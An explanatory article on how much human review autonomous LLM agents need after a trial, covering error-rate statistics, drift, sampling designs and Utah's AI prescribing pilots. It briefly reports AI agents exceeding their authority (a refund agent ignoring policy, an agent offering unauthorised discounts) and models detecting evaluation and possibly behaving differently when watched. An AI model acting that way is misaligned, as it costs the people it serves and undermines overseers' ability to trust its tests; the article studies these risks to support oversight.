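# Human oversight of autonomous LLM agents after initial calibration

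## What calibration establishes and what oversight remains

Human oversight of AI agents is how people monitor, check, correct and override them. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human input at each step. For example, it may look up an order, read a returns policy, write to a customer and issue a payment. Before relying on an agent, an organisation usually compares its work with human judgement until the results look good enough. This trial period is the initial calibration, and the human review that continues afterwards is standing review. Nobody has yet established how much standing review is enough. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation consulted federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which followed that consultation,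 lists how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring among the open questions.

Suppose a retailer tests an agent that settles refund requests. Supervisors decide 400 requests, the agent decides the same 400 without seeing their answers, and the two agree on 380. The retailer accepts 95% agreement and lets the agent pay refunds. It still needs to decide what to check once the agent is running. In one real case, a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself, according to a CNBC report that DigitalToday summarised. Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, attributed this to automated decisions being made in unexpected situations, not to a technical defect. The account gives no figures, so it shows that such failures occur but not how often.

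### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The retailer's 95% agreement rate comes from one set of 400 past cases, so it carries sampling error. With 20 disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run disagreement rate is about 3.3% to 7.6%. The agreement rate also depends on the supervisors, because an agent that misreads the policy the same way they do is counted as correct.

Confidence calibration has a similar name but is a separate property. It is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the refund agent reports 99% confidence in 200 of its trial decisions. If 198 are right, its confidence is well calibrated at that level. If only 186 are right, the agent is overconfident even though it passed the trial, and 14 of its 20 errors are among the decisions it reported as nearly certain. Conversely, an agent that is right 95% of the time and reports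 95% confidence on every request has perfect confidence calibration, but that number doesn't help a reviewer find the 20 wrong decisions. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) draws a related distinction between confidence, which comes from the model, and validity, which is whether a statement of uncertainty holds under the actual conditions of use.

Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review, and the extra review costs money. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent returned a verdict with a stated confidence, and a review policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet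 5 on 72.5%. For agent and clinicians together to reach a 76% target, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. At 1,000 audits a month, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews than Sonnet 5, despite its slightly higher accuracy, because the amount of review also depends on how easily a policy can pick out the wrong verdicts. The figures come from one workflow, and 76% is a low target for clinical work.

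Chatrath and colleagues also spell out what a passed trial is a claim about. They define reliability as

R(π) = E[u(x)], with x drawn from D.

D is the population of cases, and π is the review policy in force. The score u is 1 when the work on case x meets the standard and 0 otherwise. A particular agent produces the work in a particular environment of tools and data, and a particular evaluator scores it. The researchers choose a policy on one set of cases, freeze it, and test it on held-back cases. A pass therefore applies to that combination of agent, environment, population, evaluator and policy. The retailer's 95% applies to last month's requests, model and returns rules.

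### What review can prevent and what it can only measure

Once the agent is live, the effect of a human check depends mostly on when it happens.

| Form of review | When a person acts | Can it prevent harm? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Before the agent pays, sends or deletes anything | Yes, if the approver spots the error | The errors that approvers notice |
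| Intervention during a run | While the agent is working | Partly: it stops the remaining steps | Little, unless someone logs each stop and its reason |
| Review of every output | After the run | Only if the output waits for the review | The error rate, as far as reviewers catch errors |
| Review of a sample | After the run, on randomly chosen cases | Hardly: most cases go unseen | The error rate, with a margin of error |
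| Audit of the whole process | At intervals | Not directly | Whether rules, logs and reviewers work as intended |

The familiar terms "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" describe only the upper rows. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) defines the first as direct intervention inside the decision cycle and the second as monitoring with intervention when needed. A fixed rule or a live signal can trigger a request for approval. In the design in *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the operator lists in advance the actions that need consent, such as any refund above €200, and the software coordinating the agents can also request a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. Requiring consent for every action is not a safe default because it leads to approval fatigue, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

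The same check can move from one column to another when the business process changes. If the retailer holds all refunds until 6 p.m., a supervisor who reads the day's decisions at 5 p.m. can stop a wrong payment. If the money leaves at once, the supervisor can only try to get it back. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts controls along these lines into prevention, recovery and assurance. A cap on each reviewer's workload counts as prevention, the authority to stop an agent or roll back its actions as recovery, and a test of whether reviewers catch planted errors as assurance.

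Reviewing a small random sample of an agent's decisions measures its error rate but catches few of its errors. Suppose the agent handles 500 refunds a day and gets 25 wrong. A 2% sample contains ten decisions and, on average, half an error, so nearly all the wrong refunds are issued without review. The sample is still worth taking because after 100 days supervisors have reviewed 1,000 decisions and know the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, provided the rate hasn't changed.

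Review after the fact is also easier to plan. Chatrath and colleagues observe that if a person only accepts or escalates finished work, an organisation can compare review rules by replaying saved runs. If a person steps in midway, the later steps change, so the organisation has to run or simulate the agent again. In current practice, people stay closely involved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

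### Why a passed trial does not stay valid

Some problems are present from the first day. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to a system whose purpose is flexibility, and that testing multi-step behaviour thoroughly costs more than most deployers can afford. Rao and colleagues add that identical inputs can produce different outputs, and that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in use.

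Unlike those gaps in the trial itself, drift happens over time. It is a change in the agent's error rate or behaviour caused by a change in the model, its tools, its instructions or the cases it receives. Error rate and behaviour can change independently. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring behavioural drift as the share of requests on which two successive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, abstaining or escalating. Suppose a new version decides 30 of 500 test refunds differently, correcting 15 old mistakes but getting 15 wrong that the old version got right. Behavioural drift is then 6%, although the error rate is unchanged. The measure misses changes within an outcome, such as when an agent still approves a refund but now pays the wrong amount.

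The model can change without notice. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out that a provider can alter the weights, safety policies or serving infrastructure of a rented model without changing the name organisations use to call it. In their small trial, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test on one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect a silent update, but chance could also explain the failure, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and some identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another. Kirgis and colleagues found a larger shift in ChatGPT-5. When they tested it again after two months, under the same name, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which describes that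 work, cautions that studies of this type do not state how small a change they can detect.

Changes to the settings, code and instructions around a model can have the same effect even when the model stays fixed. In March 2026 users began to complain that Claude Code, a programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default for reasoning effort on 4 March, a faulty change to how paused sessions kept earlier reasoning on 26 March, and an instruction on 16 April to keep answers short. An organisation that monitored only the model's version number would have missed all three. Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's interface were unaffected. Anthropic had tested the length instruction for weeks and found no regression, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop.

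New kinds of case can appear without any change in the software. Suppose the 5% error rate in the retailer's 400 trial requests came from 8 errors in 360 ordinary returns and 12 errors in 40 claims for damaged goods. If a bad run of deliveries then pushed damage claims from 10% to 40% of requests, the agent's overall error rate would rise to 13.3% (0.6 × 2.2% + 0.4 × 30%), even though it handled each type as well as before. This is data drift, a shift in the inputs, which *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes from concept drift, in which the right answer itself changes. If the retailer shortens its returns window from 30 days to 14, a request on day 20 looks the same but should now be refused. Unfamiliar inputs can be expensive. In another case from DigitalToday, a drinks maker's system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering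 production, which left hundreds of thousands of surplus units.

Many organisations score an agent's outputs with a judge, a language model that takes the place of a human evaluator. If the judge changes, the result looks just like agent drift on a dashboard, even though the agent is the same. When Li (2026) replaced one Gemini model with another as judge in *Who Drifted*, scores rose by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A rise of that size could hide a real fall in quality. Tying the judge to a dated version is the natural precaution, but it may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an identical experiment run in May and June on the same dated GPT-4o endpoint. The effect under study averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May and was zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers infer by elimination that the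 model was silently updated, though this is a single case.

Changes in a judge are harder to detect under self-evaluation, where an agent scores its own work or the judge runs on the same model as the agent or a closely related one. A single update can then change both the agent's work and the standard used to judge it, and the score may stay the same.

### Departures within a single run

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses "drift" to mean divergence, within a single run, from an explicit reference such as a goal, plan or policy. For example, an agent that starts out settling a complaint under the returns policy might, forty steps later, offer discounts that nobody authorised. Such a departure from instructions can happen within minutes on an agent's first day, even if its overall error rate never changes. Reviewers can find it by comparing the later steps of the run with the instructions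 at the start, whereas finding drift over time requires comparing this month's work with last month's.

A trial of short tasks gives little information about long ones. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of straying at each step, it completes ten steps without straying 90% of the time and a hundred steps 37% of the time.

One fault can cause an agent both to lose direction within a session and to drift over weeks. Engineers intended the Claude Code change of 26 March to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, so the agent increasingly lost direction as it forgot why it had chosen its course. The drift over the weeks affected only sessions that had gone idle, so a reviewer who read only short, uninterrupted sessions would have missed it.

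### The decisions that follow

On Tuesday, the retailer has to decide which refunds need approval before payment and what share of the rest supervisors should read afterwards. It also needs a way to notice if the error rate changes. If supervisors review ten decisions a day, they will see an average of 0.5 errors a day at the trial's 5% error rate and about 1.3 at 13.3%, and chance can easily hide that difference over a few days. The retailer must also decide when automated evaluation can acceptably replace the supervisors' review. These choices constrain one another. Less review saves wages but makes a change take longer to detect. An automated judge can score all 500 refunds a day, but the supervisors then have a second model to check.

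## Deciding when an agent has earned less review

The retailer in the running example accepted its refund agent because 95% agreement looked good. It had not set a pass mark before the trial, and anyone who sets one after seeing the results can place it just below them. A trial can therefore justify ending full review only if the organisation first writes down what counts as an error, how it will grade severity, what error rate it will accept, and how many cases it needs. It then reviews every one of those cases before deciding.

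Defining an error takes longer than it sounds. Paying a customer who has no claim and refusing one who has are both errors, but it is less clear how to count a correct payment sent with a letter that misquotes the policy. If supervisors settle such questions case by case during the trial, their definition can shift to match what the agent usually does. Severity also needs to be settled in advance, since a €5 overpayment shouldn't count the same as a €900 payment to a fraudster. The retailer could set one limit for errors of any kind and a much stricter one for wrong payments above €200.

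A retailer can calculate its acceptable error rate. Suppose a wrong refund costs €40 on average and a supervisor's check costs €1.20. If supervisors catch every error, checking every refund pays for itself only when more than 3% of refunds are wrong (1.20 ÷ 40), so the retailer writes down 3% as the acceptable rate. Where an error can injure someone, a calculation like this can't settle the rate, and a named manager has to choose it and defend it.

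### What a trial without errors proves

The number of cases follows from the rate. Suppose the agent gets a share p of cases wrong, each case independently of the others. The chance that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

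| Cases reviewed, no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 250 | 1.19% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.24% |

A perfect score on 100 refunds is still compatible with almost 15 wrong refunds a day if the agent handles 500 daily. By the same formula, a trial needs 99 cases, all without error, to support a limit of 3%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Demonstrating a very low error rate takes many cases, which is one reason to reserve the strictest limits for the most harmful errors.

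The limit holds only if the trial cases are independent and resemble the cases to come. A hundred refunds from one faulty batch of kettles count as far fewer than a hundred independent tests. The limit also covers only the errors that reviewers notice. If they catch 80% of errors, a clean run of 250 cases supports a limit of about 1.5% (1.19% ÷ 0.8).

### Allowing for a few errors

Good agents often fail a trial that requires a perfect score. An agent with a true error rate of 1%, well inside the retailer's 3% limit, gets through 99 cases without an error only 37% of the time. A larger trial can allow some errors and still support the same limit.

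| Cases | Errors allowed | Chance that an agent with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 37% |
| 157 | 1 | 53% |
| 208 | 2 | 65% |
| 348 | 5 | 86% |

In each row, an agent whose true error rate is 3% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. Reviewing more cases lowers the chance of rejecting an agent that should pass. The retailer has to pick its row before the trial starts. If it plans for 99 cases, finds one error and then switches to the 157-case version, it has given the agent two chances to pass.

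When an organisation wants an estimate as well as a verdict, it can compute an interval. Suppose reviewers dispute 10 of 250 decisions, an observed rate of 4%. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions near zero, is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.04 and n = 250 it runs from 2.2% to 7.2%. An agent with 96% agreement on 250 cases may therefore be wrong about one time in 14, provided the disputes are the agent's errors. They may not be. If a second reviewer finds that nine of the ten were refusals of valid claims and one was a wrong payment, the 95% upper limit on wrong payments is about 1.9%.

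### Repeated attempts and separate strata

An agent that fails its trial usually gets another, and each attempt gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 3% has a 5% chance of completing a 99-case trial without an error. If the retailer keeps testing until it passes, the chance rises to 22% within five attempts and 40% within ten. A certificate earned on the tenth attempt looks the same as one earned on the first, so anyone judging it needs to know how many trials came before. Supervisors also make a lucky pass more likely within a single trial if they keep adding cases until the running error rate falls below the pass mark.

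Retesting is still legitimate, especially after developers have fixed something. It needs new cases because the developers have already adjusted the agent to the old ones. It also needs a stricter standard. One method splits the 5% risk over the attempts, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. For a 3% limit, the first attempt requires 122 clean cases, the second 144 and the third 167.

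An agent can also pass overall while doing badly in one stratum, meaning a group of similar cases such as one task type. In the retailer's trial, the agent made 8 errors in 360 ordinary returns. The interval for that error rate is 1.1% to 4.3%, so a larger trial might show that the rate is below 3%. The agent also made 12 errors in 40 damage claims, where the interval is 18% to 45%, so these should stay under full review. If the retailer had tested the two separately, it could have moved towards releasing ordinary returns from full review without also releasing damage claims.

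Testing each stratum separately requires more reviews and creates more chances for error. If ten strata each sit exactly at the limit and each is tested at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes wrongly is 40%. Keeping that overall risk at 5% requires 174 clean cases per stratum instead of 99. An organisation with dozens of task types can't review that many cases for all of them, so it must either merge strata that carry similar risks or leave some under full review.

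### How Utah staged its prescribing pilots

Utah has written a version of this procedure into contracts. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive professional rules while a company tests an AI product under monitoring. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first such pilot for prescriptions on 6 January. Doctronic's agent checks a patient's identity, pill bottle and dispensing record, and asks about side effects and other medicines. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

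The parties signed the contract in October 2025, although the public version is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

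Accounts of the first stage differ. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, says physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in *JAMA Health Forum*, says they check the first 250 patients. The contract confirms the article's account, since it specifies 250 patients "processed through the system" and does not divide them by class. Under the law firm's version, a first stage with no errors would put an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate in each drug class. Under the actual terms, that limit applies only to all classes combined. If ten of the 250 patients took blood thinners, finding no errors among those ten would rule out only error rates above 26% for that class.

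In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot that goes further by letting the AI issue first prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the review schedule for Nolla Health's acne service, which chooses from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reported that month that the system was already prescribing for some patients. A third company, Legion, renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, and its schedule is the only one of these with numerical pass marks. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

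| Pilot | Physician approves first | Physician reviews afterwards | Later review | Upper limit after each stage, if no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals of about 190 drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | 1.2%, then 0.24% |
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | 1.2%, then 0.24% |
| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample | 3.0%, then 0.6% |

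These are the best limits the schedules can establish, and they apply only to an agent with a perfect record. Legion's pass marks are much looser. "More than 98%" of 250 allows four disagreements, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. An agent whose physicians would disagree with it 3% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing. To establish with 95% confidence that disagreement is below 2%, Legion could allow only one disagreement in the 250. The second-stage pass mark allows nine disagreements in 1,000, but establishing a rate below 1% with the same confidence would require four or fewer. Legion's figures are still far better than none. Doctronic's contract lists what the company must benchmark, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no value for any of it.

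Nolla's smaller first stage is easier to defend than it looks, because a wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. A limit of 3% may be tolerable for acne creams but not for blood thinners. But creams can still cause harm, and a first prescription requires a diagnosis, while a renewal relies largely on one an earlier doctor made.

In the second stage, physicians can no longer stop a wrong prescription before it goes out. Even if the first stage turns up no errors, the true error rate could be 1.2%. At that rate, Doctronic would make about 12 wrong decisions among its next 1,000 patients before anyone reviewed the decisions.

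Combining the two stages to get 0.24% is valid only if the agent stays the same throughout. Doctronic's contract provides for regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety settings, and for feeding clinical outcomes back into training. These are sensible improvements, but if the agent changes substantially after patient 600, the first 600 reviews describe an earlier version. The early patients may also differ from later ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges an unknown self-selection bias among users in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Reviewing ordinary patients' cases also doesn't test how the agent handles people who try to deceive it. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, according to the office's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office judged that the pilot's safeguards made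 harm to typical users unlikely.

The memorandum, dated 6 May, also shows the state beginning to treat drug classes differently. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the agent would have to ask about signs of bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and it would send the case to a physician if any answer was yes. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. These groups are effectively strata with separate safeguards, though the memorandum doesn't give them separate trial sizes.

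### Who can end a stage

Read literally, Doctronic's contract moves the pilot to its second stage at patient 251, based on the patient count alone. It names nobody who must approve the move. The state described a stricter arrangement in April 2026, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter signed by the directors of the AI office and the licensing division. Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in the first stage before the second begins, and the system must be deemed safe in both before the third. The letter gives no figure for consistent safety either, so officials must judge whether Doctronic has demonstrated it.

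The AI office can require further safeguards and can end the contract at any time for any reason, and its director can approve written amendments to Doctronic's protocol after consulting the licensing division. The state tightened some terms for Nolla. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the Division of Professional Licensing*, all parties must sign any amendment to the protocol, and outside auditors vetted by the office may receive data for statistical validation. Nolla also may not disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. The state had found such disclaimers in Doctronic's terms and asked for changes.

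The medical licensing board receives the benchmarking results under the Doctronic contract but has no vote, and the state regards its role as advisory. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members sent a letter asking for the programme's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Their clinical objection was that a refill is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust the dose, look for new interactions and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

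The state refused the next day. It wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the programme was already operating at the standard of care. That is a good answer about the risk in April, but it does little to answer the board's objection, which applies most strongly to the later stages, when no physician sees the patient's answers before the renewal goes out. The state did invite the board to examine agreement and escalation rates as data came in. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking only for himself, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the earlier message amounted to "no, you don't have a say in it". The newspaper also reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

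The pilot has moved more slowly than its critics feared. After about three months, the state had received two monthly reports and no reports of serious safety incidents, and it said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions. In mid-July, six months after launch, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill, although Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Either fewer than 250 patients had gone through the system by then, or the state had kept the company in the first stage beyond the 250 patients set in the contract. The absence of serious incidents is weak evidence at this scale, because even 250 patients without one would rule out only a rate above 1.2%, assuming someone would have reported any incident. The contract requires Doctronic to pass on adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, which is a weaker requirement than following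 patients up.

Time limits also put pressure on such a decision. Doctronic's contract runs for twelve months from signature, to October 2026, and can be extended once by up to a year. A company that spends most of its term in the first stage has a commercial reason to want to move to the next, so agreeing on a pass mark at the outset protects the officials as well as the patients.

### What agreement with a physician measures

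All three companies' trials rely on a comparison with physicians. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited a study in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 cases. With four mismatches, the 95% interval for disagreement is 0.3% to 2.0%, a strong result by the standards above. But the cases were urgent-care consultations, in which patients arrive with a new complaint, so a match doesn't establish that the system can tell when a long-standing prescription is no longer appropriate. The agreement rate also depends heavily on what the researchers choose to compare. In the same study, the leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of cases. Two of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

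The state's own early data are closer to the task. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, TechTarget reported, and physicians agreed with it in most cases. If 250 patients each make one request, about 180 receive a recommendation to renew, and only those 180 can include a wrong renewal. If physicians find no errors, the upper limit on the rate of wrong renewals is therefore 1.7%, compared with 1.2% for errors across all decisions. An agent can also raise its agreement rate by escalating anything difficult, which is safe but leaves the physicians with the work. Doctronic's contract partly addresses this by requiring separate agreement rates for renewals that the AI accepts and those it denies.

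Disagreements also differ in how much harm they could have caused. Doctronic graded its disputed cases with a published medical risk scale, and all the cases it reported fell between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that the system generally erred on the side of caution. These results are reassuring about the disputes physicians raised, but they don't show how many errors physicians missed, and the company supplied the analysis. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and third-party validation of the reported data.

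According to the same slides, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement between clinicians is a better benchmark than 100%, since doctors reviewing the same refill can reasonably differ. If two physicians deciding independently agreed on 94% of renewals, an agent as good as either of them would probably fail Legion's fixed 98% pass mark. If it passed anyway, one plausible explanation would be that the reviewers had seen its recommendation and gone along with it. Having physicians decide before they see the AI's answer avoids that problem, and having a second physician review a subset of cases shows how much disagreement is normal.

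Physicians who decide independently can still make the same mistakes as the AI, just as the retailer's supervisors could. The dispensing record that Doctronic consults lists which prescriptions a patient has filled. According to the state's memorandum, a full health record may also show kidney function, blood pressure trends, a recent pregnancy, or a discharge note stopping a drug that still appears active. If the physician sees only that dispensing record, the physician and the AI can agree on all 250 patients and both miss one whose kidneys are failing. In a joint letter about the pilot, the American College of Physicians wrote that agreement rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe for independent use across real patient populations.

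The state argues that ordinary care also often relies on limited records. Pharmacists in most states can extend a prescription from the dispensing history in some circumstances, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and busy clinics approve refills in batches. However, the state concedes in the memorandum that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can make up for missing records by talking to or examining the patient. As a compromise, the office requires Doctronic to encourage patients to share their health record or take a free video appointment, but patients may decline both.

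If the alternative is a clinic that renews prescriptions without looking, agreement with its physicians may be an adequate standard, and a patient who would otherwise run out of medicine gains from a quick renewal. To establish that the renewals are right, reviewers need to check some of the trial cases against a better reference than a physician with the same information. They could take 60 of the first 250 patients at random, obtain their full records with consent, and decide each renewal again. If they found no wrong renewals among the 60, the upper limit on the error rate would be 4.9%. That is much looser than the 1.2% from agreement alone, but it would cover the errors that agreement can't detect.

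## Choosing what people still review and how often

Once people stop reviewing everything an agent does, they still have two jobs. They review certain cases before the agent acts, to stop harmful mistakes, and they review a random sample of the rest to estimate how often the agent is wrong there. Time spent on one job does little for the other. For example, a supervisor who approves only large payments prevents expensive errors but learns nothing about how often the agent gets small payments wrong.

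Suppose the retailer can spare four hours of supervisors' time a day. At three minutes a check, they can review 80 of 500 refunds.

### Cases that must reach a person

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, IMDA, advises organisations in its 2026 framework for AI agents to define checkpoints that need human approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Turning that into a rule takes some arithmetic. On average, a check before payment saves

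error rate × catch rate × the loss that nobody could recover afterwards,

where the catch rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer detects. A check costs the retailer €1.20. If supervisors catch everything, checking a damage claim saves €12 (30% × €40), ten times its cost. Checking an ordinary return saves only €0.89 (2.2% × €40), so approving all of them loses money. An ordinary return becomes worth checking when an error would lose more than about €54 (1.20 ÷ 2.2%). That threshold is soft. The trial left the error rate anywhere between 1.1% and 4.3%, which puts the threshold anywhere between €109 and €28.

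The retailer doesn't have enough staff time for every review that would save more than it costs. If 15 ordinary returns a day exceed €200 and another 60 fall between €54 and €200, approving all 75 plus the 50 damage claims takes 6.25 hours. The retailer therefore sets the limit for ordinary returns at €200 and accepts some preventable losses on smaller ones.

| Cases | Review | Checks a day | Hours a day |
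|---|---|---|---|
| Damage claims | Approval before payment | 50 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary returns above €200 | Approval before payment | 15 | 0.75 |
| The other 435 ordinary returns | Random sample after payment | 13 | 0.65 |
| Total | | 78 | 3.9 |

A person can check an action afterward if the retailer can still undo it, as with store credit that it can cancel within a week. A bank transfer has to wait for approval. Some actions involve little money but are hard to undo, such as closing a customer's account for suspected fraud. A money limit alone would miss those, so the approval list needs types of action as well as amounts.

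The agent's confidence shouldn't exempt a case from the list. Even if the agent is wrong on only 1% of its high-confidence €900 payments, checking one saves €9 on average.

The three-minute review time is also an assumption, and it suits short tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found Claude Code working alone for longer stretches. If a reviewer needs half an hour to follow what an agent did, the check costs €12. At a 2.2% error rate, that check is worth its cost only when an error would lose more than €540.

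When more cases qualify for review than people can read, somebody has to rank them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the probability of error by its severity and by how easily a reviewer could fix it, then dividing by the cost of the review. The paper compares this formula with ranking by probability of error alone, using 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with room for 144 reviews. Nearly all the answers selected by either method were wrong, but the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of the errors selected by the formula, compared with about 43 of those selected by probability alone.

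However, the fuller formula left more harm unreviewed when the researchers weighted errors by severity, because the severe errors in their test were hard to fix. They also planted the errors themselves and gave credit only for correcting them, not for blocking a bad answer. Someone approving refunds can refuse a payment without working out the right amount, so how easy an error is to fix should count for much less in the retailer's ranking.

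### Random samples and the cases an agent is sure about

Each day, 435 ordinary returns go out without approval, or about 10,000 a month. Supervisors read 300 of these as an audit sample, a set of outputs chosen by a known random rule so that people can estimate the error rate. In a simple random sample, every case has the same chance of selection. A short program can draw the cases as they finish. Reading the first 13 each morning would not replace random selection, because requests that arrive overnight may differ from those that arrive at noon.

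With a true error rate of 2.2%, a sample of 300 contains between six and seven errors on average, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.83 percentage points. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that this method's estimate is unbiased but very noisy when defects are rare. If the agent got only 0.2% of returns wrong, 55% of such samples would contain no errors.

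Supervisors who keep finding correct refunds will want to review the uncertain ones instead. Suppose the agent marks 1,000 of the month's 10,000 returns as uncertain.

| Returns | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uncertain | 1,000 | 130 | 13% |
| Agent confident | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| All | 10,000 | 220 | 2.2% |

If supervisors review only the uncertain cases, they see a 13% error rate, nearly six times the true rate. If they count every unreviewed case as correct, they get 1.3%, which leaves out 41% of the errors. Comparing monthly results can also miss a rise in errors among the confident cases. If a change in the returns rules tripled the error rate among those cases to 3%, the overall rate would rise to 4%, above the retailer's 3% limit, but the supervisors would still see 13%.

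*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the range of possible error rates when people review only some cases and assume nothing about the rest. By this formula, reviewing all 1,000 uncertain returns and none of the others shows only that the overall error rate is between 1.3% and 91.3%.

A random sample of the confident cases repairs this. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found the combination already in use: interviewed teams that had a model score each output sent low-confidence outputs to experts and also had people check a random share of the high-confidence ones. To turn the two sets of reviews into one error rate, the retailer treats the uncertain and confident returns as strata and weights each by its share of all cases:

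p̂ = Σ Wₕ p̂ₕ

Var(p̂) = Σ Wₕ² (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) Sₕ²/nₕ

Stratum h contains Nₕ cases, a share Wₕ of the total. Supervisors review nₕ of them at random and find an error rate of p̂ₕ. Sₕ², the variance of right and wrong answers within the stratum, is close to p̂ₕ(1 − p̂ₕ). The factor in brackets shrinks to zero as nₕ approaches Nₕ, so a stratum in which every case goes to approval adds no sampling error.

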